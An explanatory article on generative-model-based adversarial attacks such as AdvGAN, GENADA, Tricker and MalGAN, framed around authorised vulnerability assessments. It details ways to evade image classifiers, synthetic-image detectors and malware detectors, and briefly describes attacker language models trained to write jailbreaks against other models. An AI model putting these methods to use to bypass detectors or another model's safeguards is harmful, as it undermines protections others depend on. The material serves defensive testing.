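# Generative-AI-based attacks on machine-learning models: how they work and how vulnerability assessments use them

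## What a generative attack is and how it differs from a gradient-based one

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine-learning models learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The field is best known for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a wrong output although a person would judge them correctly. The standard way to make one is to calculate it from the gradients of the model under attack, called the target model. A generative attack uses a second model, which produces images, text or code and can make the input, choose the queries or write the attack program. Authorised testers use both approaches in vulnerability assessments, where they try to make a model fail before an attacker does.

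### One classifier, two attacks

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows the image classifier VGG-19 correctly labelling a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel by no more than 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, makes the classifier return a wrong category.

A gradient-based attack uses the classifier's gradient to decide how to change a photograph. The attacker runs the photograph through the classifier and computes the loss, a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the correct label. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, then computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel accordingly and repeats the whole calculation for each new photograph.

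Another attacker could train a separate network, a generator, in advance on thousands of photographs. The generator takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation, which is added to the photograph before the classifier scores it. Training adjusts the generator's weights until its perturbations often fool the classifier. AdvGAN is an early network of this kind. To perturb the robin photograph, the attacker runs the trained generator once and computes no gradient for that photograph. This attack is called amortised because the attacker trains the generator once and then needs little computation for each new input.

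So gradients figure in both attacks, and the difference lies in what the attacker optimises. Write $f$ for the classifier, $L$ for the loss, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ for the largest change the test allows. The gradient-based attacker solves a fresh problem for every image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The attacker with a generator $G$ solves one problem over the generator's weights $\phi$, averaged over many images:

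$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+G_\phi(x)),\,y)\big]\quad\text{with } \|G_\phi(x)\|\le\epsilon$$

With the same budget and target model, the best perturbation for each image raises the average loss at least as much as the best generator can, because the generator must use one set of weights for all images. This comparison applies to optimal solutions, which real gradient-based attacks do not reach, and it does not cover targets whose gradients the attacker cannot compute.

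### Goal, access and budget

An attack's success rate means very little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, what they can see or control, how much they may change, and what resources they may use.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for attackers' goals. It treats predictive and generative systems separately and sorts attacks by the property they violate: availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems it adds misuse, in which the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner placed on the outputs. The classes below are the ones that matter most for generative attacks.

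| Goal | What the attacker is after | Property violated | NIST identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong prediction on an altered input | Integrity | NISTAML.022 |
| Model extraction | The target's architecture or parameters, or a working copy | Privacy | NISTAML.031 |
| Model inversion | Features of the training data, such as a representative image of a class | Privacy | NISTAML.032, under data reconstruction |
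| Direct prompting attack | Restricted output, private context or misdirected actions, obtained by the system's own user | Any of the four | NISTAML.018 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Similar effects, through text planted in a document or web page that the model reads | Availability, integrity, privacy | NISTAML.015 |

Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who has a good copy of the target can compute gradients on the copy. Vassilev and colleagues note that inversion yields images that are semantically similar to the training set but does not directly recover the training images.

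A platform that prints these identifiers in its findings should check them against the body of the taxonomy, because the publication page of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists an error on page x, in the index. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agentic systems, which act through tools as well as giving answers, and has a separate index of attacks on them. Comments close on 18 December 2026.

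An attacker's access to the target model ranges from white-box, which includes its weights and gradients, to black-box, which includes only its outputs or nothing. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues places grey-box attacks in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Some black-box services return confidence scores, which an attacker can use to estimate gradients by making small changes to the input. Others return only a label, so the attacker has to search for the boundary between labels. Recent label-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the taxonomy.

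An attacker who cannot query the target freely can still attack a surrogate model and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target. Transferred examples may succeed much less often than examples made on the target itself. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that adversarial examples made directly on a network that reads handwritten digits raised its error rate to 89.4%, while examples made on a second network, trained to resist attack, produced an error rate of 40.9% on the first.

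The level of access to the target model does not determine whether an attack is generative or gradient-based. A tester can run a gradient-based attack on a surrogate model without ever seeing the target's weights, and a generator may need white-box access during training but none afterwards. For an amortised attack, an assessment should therefore record the access needed for training and for use separately.

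The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits how much the input can change under a stated measure of distance. The most common measure for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the overall size of the change, and $\ell_0$ counts the altered values. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which $x'$ is an adversarial example if its highest-scoring label differs from $y$ while $\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$.

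What counts as a small perturbation depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on handwritten digits but 0.007 on photographs. The digits' pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read them after a change of 0.25. A limit on pixel changes does not suit every attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images, and such edits can change many pixels by much more than 8/255. A test confined to small perturbations would leave out these edits. It would also leave out unrestricted adversarial examples, which a generative model may create without any original image to measure from. Someone then has to judge whether the image still shows what the attacker says it shows.

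### The gradient-based baselines: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\nabla_x L$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each input value, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$.

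A simple example classifier takes two features and computes the score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$. It outputs "yes" when $s$ is positive, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The input $(0.6,\ 0.5)$ belongs to the class "yes". Its score is $1.8 - 1.0 - 0.5 = 0.3$, so the classifier correctly outputs "yes", to which it assigns a probability of about 0.57. The attacker has a budget of 0.1.

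1. For the usual logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the input is $-(1-0.574)\times(3,\,-2)$, or about $(-1.28,\ 0.85)$.
2. The signs are $(-1,\ +1)$: lower the first feature and raise the second.
3. The step gives $(0.6-0.1,\ 0.5+0.1) = (0.5,\ 0.6)$.
4. The new score is $1.5 - 1.2 - 0.5 = -0.2$. The probability of "yes" falls to about 0.45 and the answer flips.

The score dropped by 0.5, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1\times(3+2)$. No other change within the budget could lower it further, because FGSM is exact for a linear model like this one. Images are so vulnerable because this sum grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, the size of a small digit image, and the same average weight of 2.5, a budget of 0.1 could shift the score by 196. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised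 a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. In the form that Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes out, with the gradient taken afresh at each new point, the update is

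$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ projects the result back into the allowed region around the original input. Durgule's settings are typical: a random starting point inside the region, 20 steps of $0.25\epsilon$, clipping to valid pixel values, and three restarts, of which the worst result for the model counts. On the two-feature classifier PGD gains nothing. The signs never change, so four steps of 0.025 from the original input reach $(0.5,\ 0.6)$ and the projection holds the point there. It earns its extra cost only where the gradient turns along the way.

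Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss. This is good evidence about the loss, but the attacker's goal is a wrong label, which a higher loss does not guarantee. Liu and colleagues give a case where one perturbed image had a loss of 1.196 and still received its correct label, which had a probability of 30% against 20% for the runner-up. Another perturbation of the same image reached a loss of only 1.057 but succeeded, because a single wrong label had risen to 57%. A generator trained on that loss can fail in the same way.

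### What the generative models produce and what steers them

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and its output provides the training signal for the generator. The possible lists of numbers form the latent space, where a small change to the numbers usually changes the image in a coherent way, such as by turning a face slightly. An attacker can search this space for images that the target model gets wrong, or add a term to the generator's training objective that rewards producing such images.

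Diffusion models learn to remove noise. To make an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. A text prompt or class label can steer the process, and so can starting from a partly noised photograph instead of pure noise. Because the image forms gradually, an attacker with gradients from a classifier can also change it slightly at each step.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. Those probabilities depend on the text already in its context, which can include instructions, examples and, in an attack, the target's earlier replies. Further training has a longer-lasting effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe training a model to write jailbreaks (prompts that get round another model's restrictions), with the score from a classifier of harmful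 output as the reward. A language model connected to tools can also write a program, run it and revise it based on the results.

### Where "literature attack" fits

Assessment tools often offer a third category, the literature attack, which is a published attack that someone has re-implemented and a tester runs from a catalogue with standard settings. CleverHans, an early catalogue, is a software library that runs FGSM with one function call, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). "Literature" refers to where an attack came from and "gradient-based" to how it computes its result, so an attack can be both. Published generative attacks also exist, and they are literature attacks too when a catalogue includes them.

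| Attack | Gradient-based | Literature | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from a toolkit | Yes | Yes | No |
| A published search that uses only the target's labels, from a toolkit | No | Yes | No |
| A published perturbation generator, from a toolkit | No, once trained | Yes | Yes |
| A prompt that a language model writes for one test | No | No | Yes |
| A new gradient method that a coding agent programs | Yes | No | Yes |

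A tool that reports results under the three headings as if they were separate may count one attack twice, or attribute to a generative model a result that came from a gradient. It is safer to record the mechanism and the origin in separate fields. The record also needs the implementation and its settings, because the name of a published attack does not fully specify it. For example, the CleverHans report prints the FGSM formula without the sign function, which would produce a different attack that changes some pixels a lot and others hardly at all.

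Tests at standard settings can also miss weaknesses, because some defences hide or distort the gradient so that FGSM and PGD fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others that broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. A model that withstands the catalogued attacks has been shown to resist only those attacks at those settings, and a determined attacker would design a new one.

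### The three jobs

A generative model can produce the attack input itself. The perturbation generator does this, and so does an image generator that creates an image from scratch to fool a classifier. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues describe a loop in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the attempt worked. The attacker model can then refine its prompt using only query access to the target.

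A generator can also produce queries for model extraction, in which the attacker uses a target model's answers to build a copy of it. These queries don't need to fool the target. The attacker often lacks the target's training data and has to find inputs whose answers reveal the most about the model. Success is measured by how closely the copy matches the target, which a per-query attack success rate doesn't capture.

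The remaining job is to write the attack program. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits and runs code, proposes an attack, measures how often it succeeds and then revises the code. The finished program may be an ordinary gradient-based attack that contains no generative model. A tester can rerun it, inspect it and add it to the catalogue.

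## Networks trained to produce the perturbation

AdvGAN is the usual starting point for perturbation generators. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) added the target model to a GAN's generator and discriminator. Many later attacks keep this three-part arrangement and change one part or one term in the loss.

### How AdvGAN trains its generator

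A training step runs as follows.

1. The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size.
2. The discriminator $D$ receives the perturbed image $x+G(x)$ and estimates whether it is an unaltered image.
3. The target model $f$, whose weights stay fixed, scores the same perturbed image.
4. Backpropagation carries the loss back through $f$ and $D$ to the generator, whose weights change to lower it. The discriminator has its own update, which makes it better at spotting perturbed images.

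The loss has three terms, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ setting their relative weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the target's loss measured against a wrong label the attacker has chosen, so it falls as the target's prediction moves towards that label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is meant to keep the perturbed images realistic, and it falls as the discriminator rates them as more likely to be real. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ is the average of $\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$, a penalty on perturbations larger than $c$. With $c=2$, a perturbation of size 1.5 has a penalty of 0 and one of size 2.6 has a penalty of 0.6. Because the penalty doesn't enforce a hard limit, a trained generator can still exceed $c$ on some images, and a test with a fixed budget has to clip the output.

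Xiao and colleagues measured each term's contribution on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3. A generator trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ and a plain penalty on the perturbation's size succeeded on 86.2% of attempts. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, probably because a plain penalty keeps shrinking the perturbation even when it is already within the budget. Adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. This last gain is harder to explain, because the discriminator is meant to make the perturbed images realistic and does not directly train the generator to fool the target.

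After training, the attacker needs only the generator, which Xiao and colleagues call a "semi-whitebox" attack. Their generator perturbed 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately.

Fifty online workers compared original images with their AdvGAN versions and chose the more realistic image in each pair. They chose the AdvGAN version 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance. However, the perturbation budget was only 0.01, and many attacks would be hard to see at that size.

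### Targets that only answer queries

Training AdvGAN requires gradients from the target. If the attacker can only query the target, they can train a surrogate model to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation, and then train the generator against the surrogate.

In static distillation, the attacker sends the target a set of ordinary images, trains the surrogate on the target's outputs and then freezes it. The surrogate is never trained on perturbed images, so its outputs may match the target's on ordinary images but differ on the ones the generator produces. If they differ, the generator learns to exploit errors that only the surrogate makes.

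Dynamic distillation alternates between training the generator and training the surrogate. In each round, the attacker trains the generator against the current surrogate, sends the new perturbed images to the target, and retrains the surrogate on the target's outputs together with the original images. The surrogate therefore keeps improving on the kind of images the generator produces.

| Target model | Data | Success, static | Success, dynamic |
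|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The gap is widest on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Static distillation did well only on Model C, whose architecture the surrogate shared. A tester who ran only the static version against the ResNet would report a 10.3% attack success rate and might conclude that the model was fairly safe. The dynamic version sends new queries in every round, so a limit or a price on queries affects it much more.

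### The MNIST challenge figure

The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports first place in a public contest "with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the accuracy that the contest's digit classifier, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, kept under AdvGAN's black-box attack. The leaderboard ranked attacks by this accuracy, with lower figures meaning stronger attacks. The classifier was wrong on 7.24% of images, so a platform that recorded 92.76% as the attack's success rate would overstate it almost thirteenfold.

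AdvGAN was the strongest of the four attacks in the white-box version, but the defended classifier still had 88.93% accuracy against it. Accuracy was 91.69% under the image-by-image optimisation attack, 93.66% under PGD and 95.23% under FGSM.

Xiao and colleagues also built adversarial examples on undefended models and tested them on defended versions of the same architectures. AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of 15 comparisons, though the rates were low. On a ResNet trained against an iterative attack, it reached 29.47%, compared with 22.8% for FGSM. The attackers did not know about the defence, so the figures measure transfer and are weak evidence of what an informed attacker could do.

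### Relatives and descendants

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, had trained attack networks the year before without a discriminator. Their loss combines the distance between the original and altered images with the distance between the target's scores and a desired set of scores. The desired scores put the attacker's label first and leave the other labels in their original order. If a classifier ranks the labels 3, 8, 5 and the attacker wants 7, the attack aims for 7, 3, 8, 5. Keeping the order is meant to keep the change to the image small. Cutting the weight on image distance from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one network's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but made the digits look less like the originals.

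The networks' attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. One network succeeded on 82.5% of attempts against its own target, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other digit classifiers. One of those four had the same architecture as the target and differed only in its random starting weights. The success rate against it was just 15.7%, so the network had evidently learned weaknesses specific to the target's weights.

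Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, enforced the budget exactly by multiplying the generator's output by $\min(1,\ \epsilon/\|G(x)\|_p)$, which shrinks any output that is too large to the limit. With a budget of 10/255, their generator changed 98.3% of the predictions of Inception-v3, a photograph classifier. Each perturbation against that model took 0.28 milliseconds on average to generate. They also trained generators to produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the target when added to almost any image.

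Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator to the universal version, whereas AdvGAN's discriminator appeared to help. The two experiments used different data and different kinds of perturbation, so the results don't contradict each other, but a tester should not assume that a discriminator will strengthen an attack.

Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, gave the generator features from inside the target instead of the image itself. The attack's success rate on an undefended ResNet-32 rose from 94.7% to 97.2%. However, the attacker now needs access to the target, or a copy of it, to extract those features from each new image. Their comparison on defended models swaps the labels on AdvGAN's results for two of the defences, ensemble training and iterative training.

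Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, criticised AdvGAN for large perturbations and limited transfer. Their generator changes the image over several small steps, much as PGD does, but learns the steps from data. They also set separate perturbation budgets for training and testing, because they had observed that a generator trained with a small budget can produce perturbations that still work when scaled up and that transfer better. They chose the training budget by measuring success on several target models. A tester who copies this should leave the final target out of that choice, or the transfer result will look better than it should.

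### GENADA: a generator for time series

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, applied the idea to classifiers of time series. Their generator produces

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\tanh(G(x))$$

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so multiplying its output by $\epsilon$ ensures that no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 0.139 and a raw output of 3 becomes 0.299. After training, the attacker replaces tanh with the sign function, and both changes become 0.3, the full budget. The sign function would not work during training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the generator would learn nothing.

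All the classifiers in the study choose between two labels. The target classifier stays frozen while the generator learns to minimise the target's loss on the wrong label. Training uses no discriminator, and it needs no penalty on the perturbation's size because tanh already keeps the perturbation within the budget.

The iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator $T$ times. Each pass takes the partly altered series and changes it by at most $\epsilon/T$. Backpropagating through every pass would use a lot of memory, so training computes gradients only for the last three. Training starts with three passes and adds one per epoch (a full run through the training data) until it reaches $T$.

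A third variant copies an attack. The attacker runs iFGSM, an iterative form of FGSM, on the training series once and stores the perturbations. The generator, called the student, then learns to reproduce them by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|\delta^{S}(x)-\delta^{T}(x)\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\delta^{S}(x)\|_2^2$$

where $\delta^{S}$ is the student's perturbation and $\delta^{T}$ is the stored one. The optional second term favours small changes. AdvGAN's distillation copies the target model, whereas this one copies the attacker, and it needs no gradients from the target once the stored set exists. The student keeps tanh in use after training, because many of the stored changes lie somewhere between zero and the full budget and the sign function could not reproduce them.

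Baronov and colleagues tested GENADA on three public datasets: PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (spectra of fruit purée). They attacked a recurrent network (LSTM), a transformer (PatchTST) and a convolutional network (ResCNN). The budget was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of predictions that changed.

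| Dataset and target | FGSM | iFGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
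| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

The gradient-based iFGSM has the highest fooling rate in six of the nine rows. One of GENADA's three wins, on Strawberry with ResCNN, is by a margin of only one or two of the 370 test series. Another, on PowerCons with the LSTM, came against an iFGSM run that did worse than single-step FGSM, which suggests a problem with the baseline. The GENADA columns also show the best result from several generator architectures, and a tester would not know in advance which one to pick. More passes did not reliably help, since iGENADA beat GENADA in only four rows. The fooling rate also counts predictions that change from wrong to right, so it can overstate an attack's success.

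The copied attack worked best on Strawberry, the largest dataset, where the best students came close to the fooling rate of iFGSM, the attack they had copied. Students built on the S4 architecture beat iFGSM on two of the three Strawberry targets, although a perfect copy would only match it. On the smaller datasets, the weaker students had much lower fooling rates than iFGSM.

Baronov and colleagues report that, once trained, GENADA and iGENADA were the fastest attacks they tested on a single RTX A5000 graphics card. They show the timings only in a scatter plot, so the study supports the ranking but gives no numerical training or generation times. They also report that generators work when their architecture differs from the target's, and take this as support for black-box use. This is weak evidence, because training a generator on the target's gradients requires white-box access to the target,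 whatever the generator's architecture.

### Tricker: a generator against synthetic-image detectors

Synthetic-image detectors try to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, trained a network called Tricker to redraw a synthetic image so that a detector labels it real. It has about 8 million parameters and outputs a complete image instead of a perturbation. Its loss is

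$$-\alpha\log p(\text{real}\mid\tilde{x}) + \beta\,\text{RMSE}(x,\tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the redrawn image, $p$ comes from a frozen detector, and RMSE is the root mean square difference between the pixels of the two images.

A separate Tricker was trained for each combination of four detectors and five image generators, with 4,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Before any attack, the detectors caught 90.36% of synthetic images on average. Tricker reduced this to 0.71%, compared with 2.9% for PGD and, for two newer gradient-based attacks, 1.56% (MIG) and 0.35% (MuMoDIG).

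The gradient-based attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, while Tricker had no fixed limit. On average, Tricker's images were closer to the originals by a standard measure of structural similarity, but MIG's and MuMoDIG's images were closer than Tricker's in the attacks on GramNet, the simplest of the detectors.

Tricker was weaker against detectors it had not trained on. On average, these detectors still caught 67.96% of its images, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. Results varied widely between detectors. Training Tricker on the detector RINE cut GramNet's detection rate to 6.20%, but when Tricker was trained on GramNet, RINE still caught 96.36% of its images, no worse than without an attack. Changing the image source mattered less, with some exceptions. For example, the detector D³ still caught 42.58% of images from the generator BigGAN when Tricker had trained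 only on images from other sources.

Ordinary JPEG compression also reversed some of Tricker's effect. After compression at quality 75, the detectors Tricker had trained on caught 32.15% of its images, compared with 0.46% of MIG's. An assessment has to compress unattacked images in the same way as a control. Compression alone lowered average detection to 55.07% and GramNet's to 0.48%, so even an attack that did nothing would look almost perfect against GramNet after compression.

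### The amortisation gap

A generator that does well on average may still miss the best perturbation for a particular input. The shortfall is the amortisation gap:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y) \;-\; L(f(x+G(x)),y)$$

A generator that keeps to the perturbation budget cannot do better than the best perturbation within that budget. It may do worse because a single set of weights may not produce the best perturbation for every input, because training stopped early, or because the input is unlike the training data. AdvGAN could still beat PGD on the MNIST challenge because PGD does not always find the best perturbation either.

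The term comes from statistics, where a network called an encoder estimates in one pass the settings of a probability distribution that a slower search could find for a given data point. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) gives an example in which a gradient search on a single handwritten digit finds a better solution than the encoder's estimate. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found that amortisation caused about half of the total error on MNIST and a larger share on harder image sets, and that a larger encoder reduced it. These figures do not carry over to attacks, but if attacks followed the same pattern, the performance of a generator tuned on digits would be a poor guide to how well it would do on detailed photographs.

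Baronov and colleagues offer a theorem that limits the average gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\text{gap}(x)] \le \frac{K}{2}\eta^2 + \frac{g^2}{2\mu}$$

$K$ describes how quickly the gradient of the loss changes, and $\eta$ is the largest distance between the best generator's output and the best perturbation. The second term accounts for unfinished training. In it, $g$ is the size of the gradient remaining when training stops, and $\mu$ describes the steepness of the training problem.

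The first term is too small in general, because it treats the loss as flat at the best perturbation. That perturbation usually lies at the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising. The two-feature classifier with the score $3x_1-2x_2-0.5$ shows the error. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM's change of $(-0.1,\ +0.1)$ lowered the score by 0.50, the most that budget allows. A generator that outputs $(-0.1,\ +0.08)$ lowers it by only 0.46. The score is linear, so $K=0$ and the first term gives no shortfall, yet the actual shortfall is 0.04. A correct version needs an extra term that grows in proportion to $\eta$, so small errors by the generator weaken the attack more than the theorem suggests.

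One remedy is to start from the network's output and refine it separately for each input, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes for encoders. An attacker could run a few steps of PGD on the generator's output, but this requires the target's gradients again and uses up some of the time the generator saved.

### When training pays for itself

A generator is worth training for speed only if the attacker has enough inputs to attack. The break-even point is

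$$N = \frac{\text{training cost}}{\text{gradient cost per input} - \text{generator cost per input}}$$

Suppose training takes 3,600 seconds, a gradient-based attack takes 0.05 seconds per input, and the generator takes 0.0005 seconds. The two methods then take the same total time at $N = 3{,}600/0.0495$, or about 73,000 inputs. For a test of 1,000 inputs, the gradient-based attack would finish in 50 seconds, while the generator would need an hour of training first.

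The number of images needed before a generator saves time depends heavily on which attack it replaces. If we again assume an hour of training, AdvGAN's published timings imply that it would need at least 60 million images to save time over FGSM, which took about 0.00006 seconds per image. It would need at most 334 to save time over the optimisation attack, which took more than 10.8 seconds per image.

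Awad and colleagues found that Tricker takes about 0.013 seconds per image on every detector. The training times below are their time per epoch multiplied by the average number of epochs.

| Detector | Training | MIG, per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 160 min | 15.78 s | 608 images | 5.55 s | 1,730 images |
| GramNet | 47 min | 0.37 s | 7,956 images | 0.49 s | 5,954 images |
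| RINE | 168 min | 7.79 s | 1,296 images | 2.16 s | 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 195 min | 8.85 s | 1,322 images | 2.35 s | 4,998 images |

The generator has a greater advantage against large detectors because their gradients are slow to compute. Each figure applies to one Tricker, trained on one detector and one source of images, and training all 20 would take about 47 hours. If the owner updates the detector, the tester may have to retrain the Tricker. The formula also treats every output as equally useful, so it overstates the benefit of a generator that fails more often than the attack it replaces.

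### Inputs that must obey rules

Almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image, even if it looks like noise. Programs, database rows and network traffic must follow stricter rules, and a generator that doesn't follow them can fool a classifier with an input that could never exist.

MalGAN, an early attack on malware detectors, deals with part of this problem. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) represents each program as a list of 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program uses a certain system function. The generator takes this list and some random numbers and proposes features to switch on. MalGAN then combines the proposal with the original list using a logical OR, which can add features but never remove them. If a program's list is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the proposal is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, the result is 1, 1,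 1, 0, 0. Hu and Tan ruled out removals because a program that loses the function for writing files, for instance, may stop working.

Like AdvGAN's dynamic distillation, MalGAN keeps retraining a surrogate on the target's classifications of newly generated examples. A random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, caught 95.38% of the original malware but only 0.19% of the altered lists, or 0.80% when the attacker and the detector used different training data. Hu and Tan also ran a gradient-based attack through a surrogate trained only on the original data, and the random forest still caught 90.96% of the test samples. Retraining that surrogate on the attack's own examples at every step cut detection to 46.18% on the training samples, but the random forest still caught 90.12% of the test samples. Updating the surrogate was therefore not enough by itself. Hu and Tan attribute MalGAN's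 better results to its generator, which they argue can make more complex changes than the gradient-based attack.

Retraining the detector on MalGAN's output raised the detection rate to 100%. Retraining MalGAN then reduced the rate to zero again, usually within one epoch. Repeating this cycle for ten rounds gave the same result.

All of these results concern lists of features. Hu and Tan did not rebuild the altered programs or check that they ran. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) explains why rebuilding them is hard. A detector computes features from a file, but generally no formula converts features back into a file. Editing the file to add one feature may also change others. If the attacker wants the features $x+\delta$, the real file has $x+\delta+\eta$, where $\eta$ stands for these side effects, and the detector may catch the file because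 of $\eta$. Some later GAN attacks, including GAPGAN, described in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), change the file's bytes directly.

In a table, the rules often link columns. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, give the example of a credit record, where the average transaction cannot exceed the largest one. They added a repair layer, which makes a small correction to any generated row that breaks a rule. If a row has an average of 120 and a maximum of 100, the layer can lower the average or raise the maximum, depending on the order in which it repairs the columns. The layer can run during training, so that the generator learns from repaired rows, or only after it.

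On Heloc, a credit dataset, repair after training raised the success rate of the paper's best generator against one classifier from 31% to 93%. The classifier was wrong on 28% of unaltered rows, and the success rate includes those errors. Two gradient-based attacks adapted to the same rules reached 27% and 32%, while a genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by repeated mutation and selection, reached 99%. The generator did much worse on another dataset, WiDS, where its success rate against this classifier was below the error rate on unaltered data. The paper gives the budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.

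Network-intrusion detectors often read flows, which are numerical summaries of a connection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lets the attacker change what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim replies. After each change, the test rounds whole-number features, clips values to the range in the training data, and reorders related values so that the mean lies between the minimum and the maximum. The paper sets the perturbation budget on a logarithmic scale, where 0.05 lets a typical feature grow by about 18% and the largest budget, 0.5, would allow roughly a fivefold increase.

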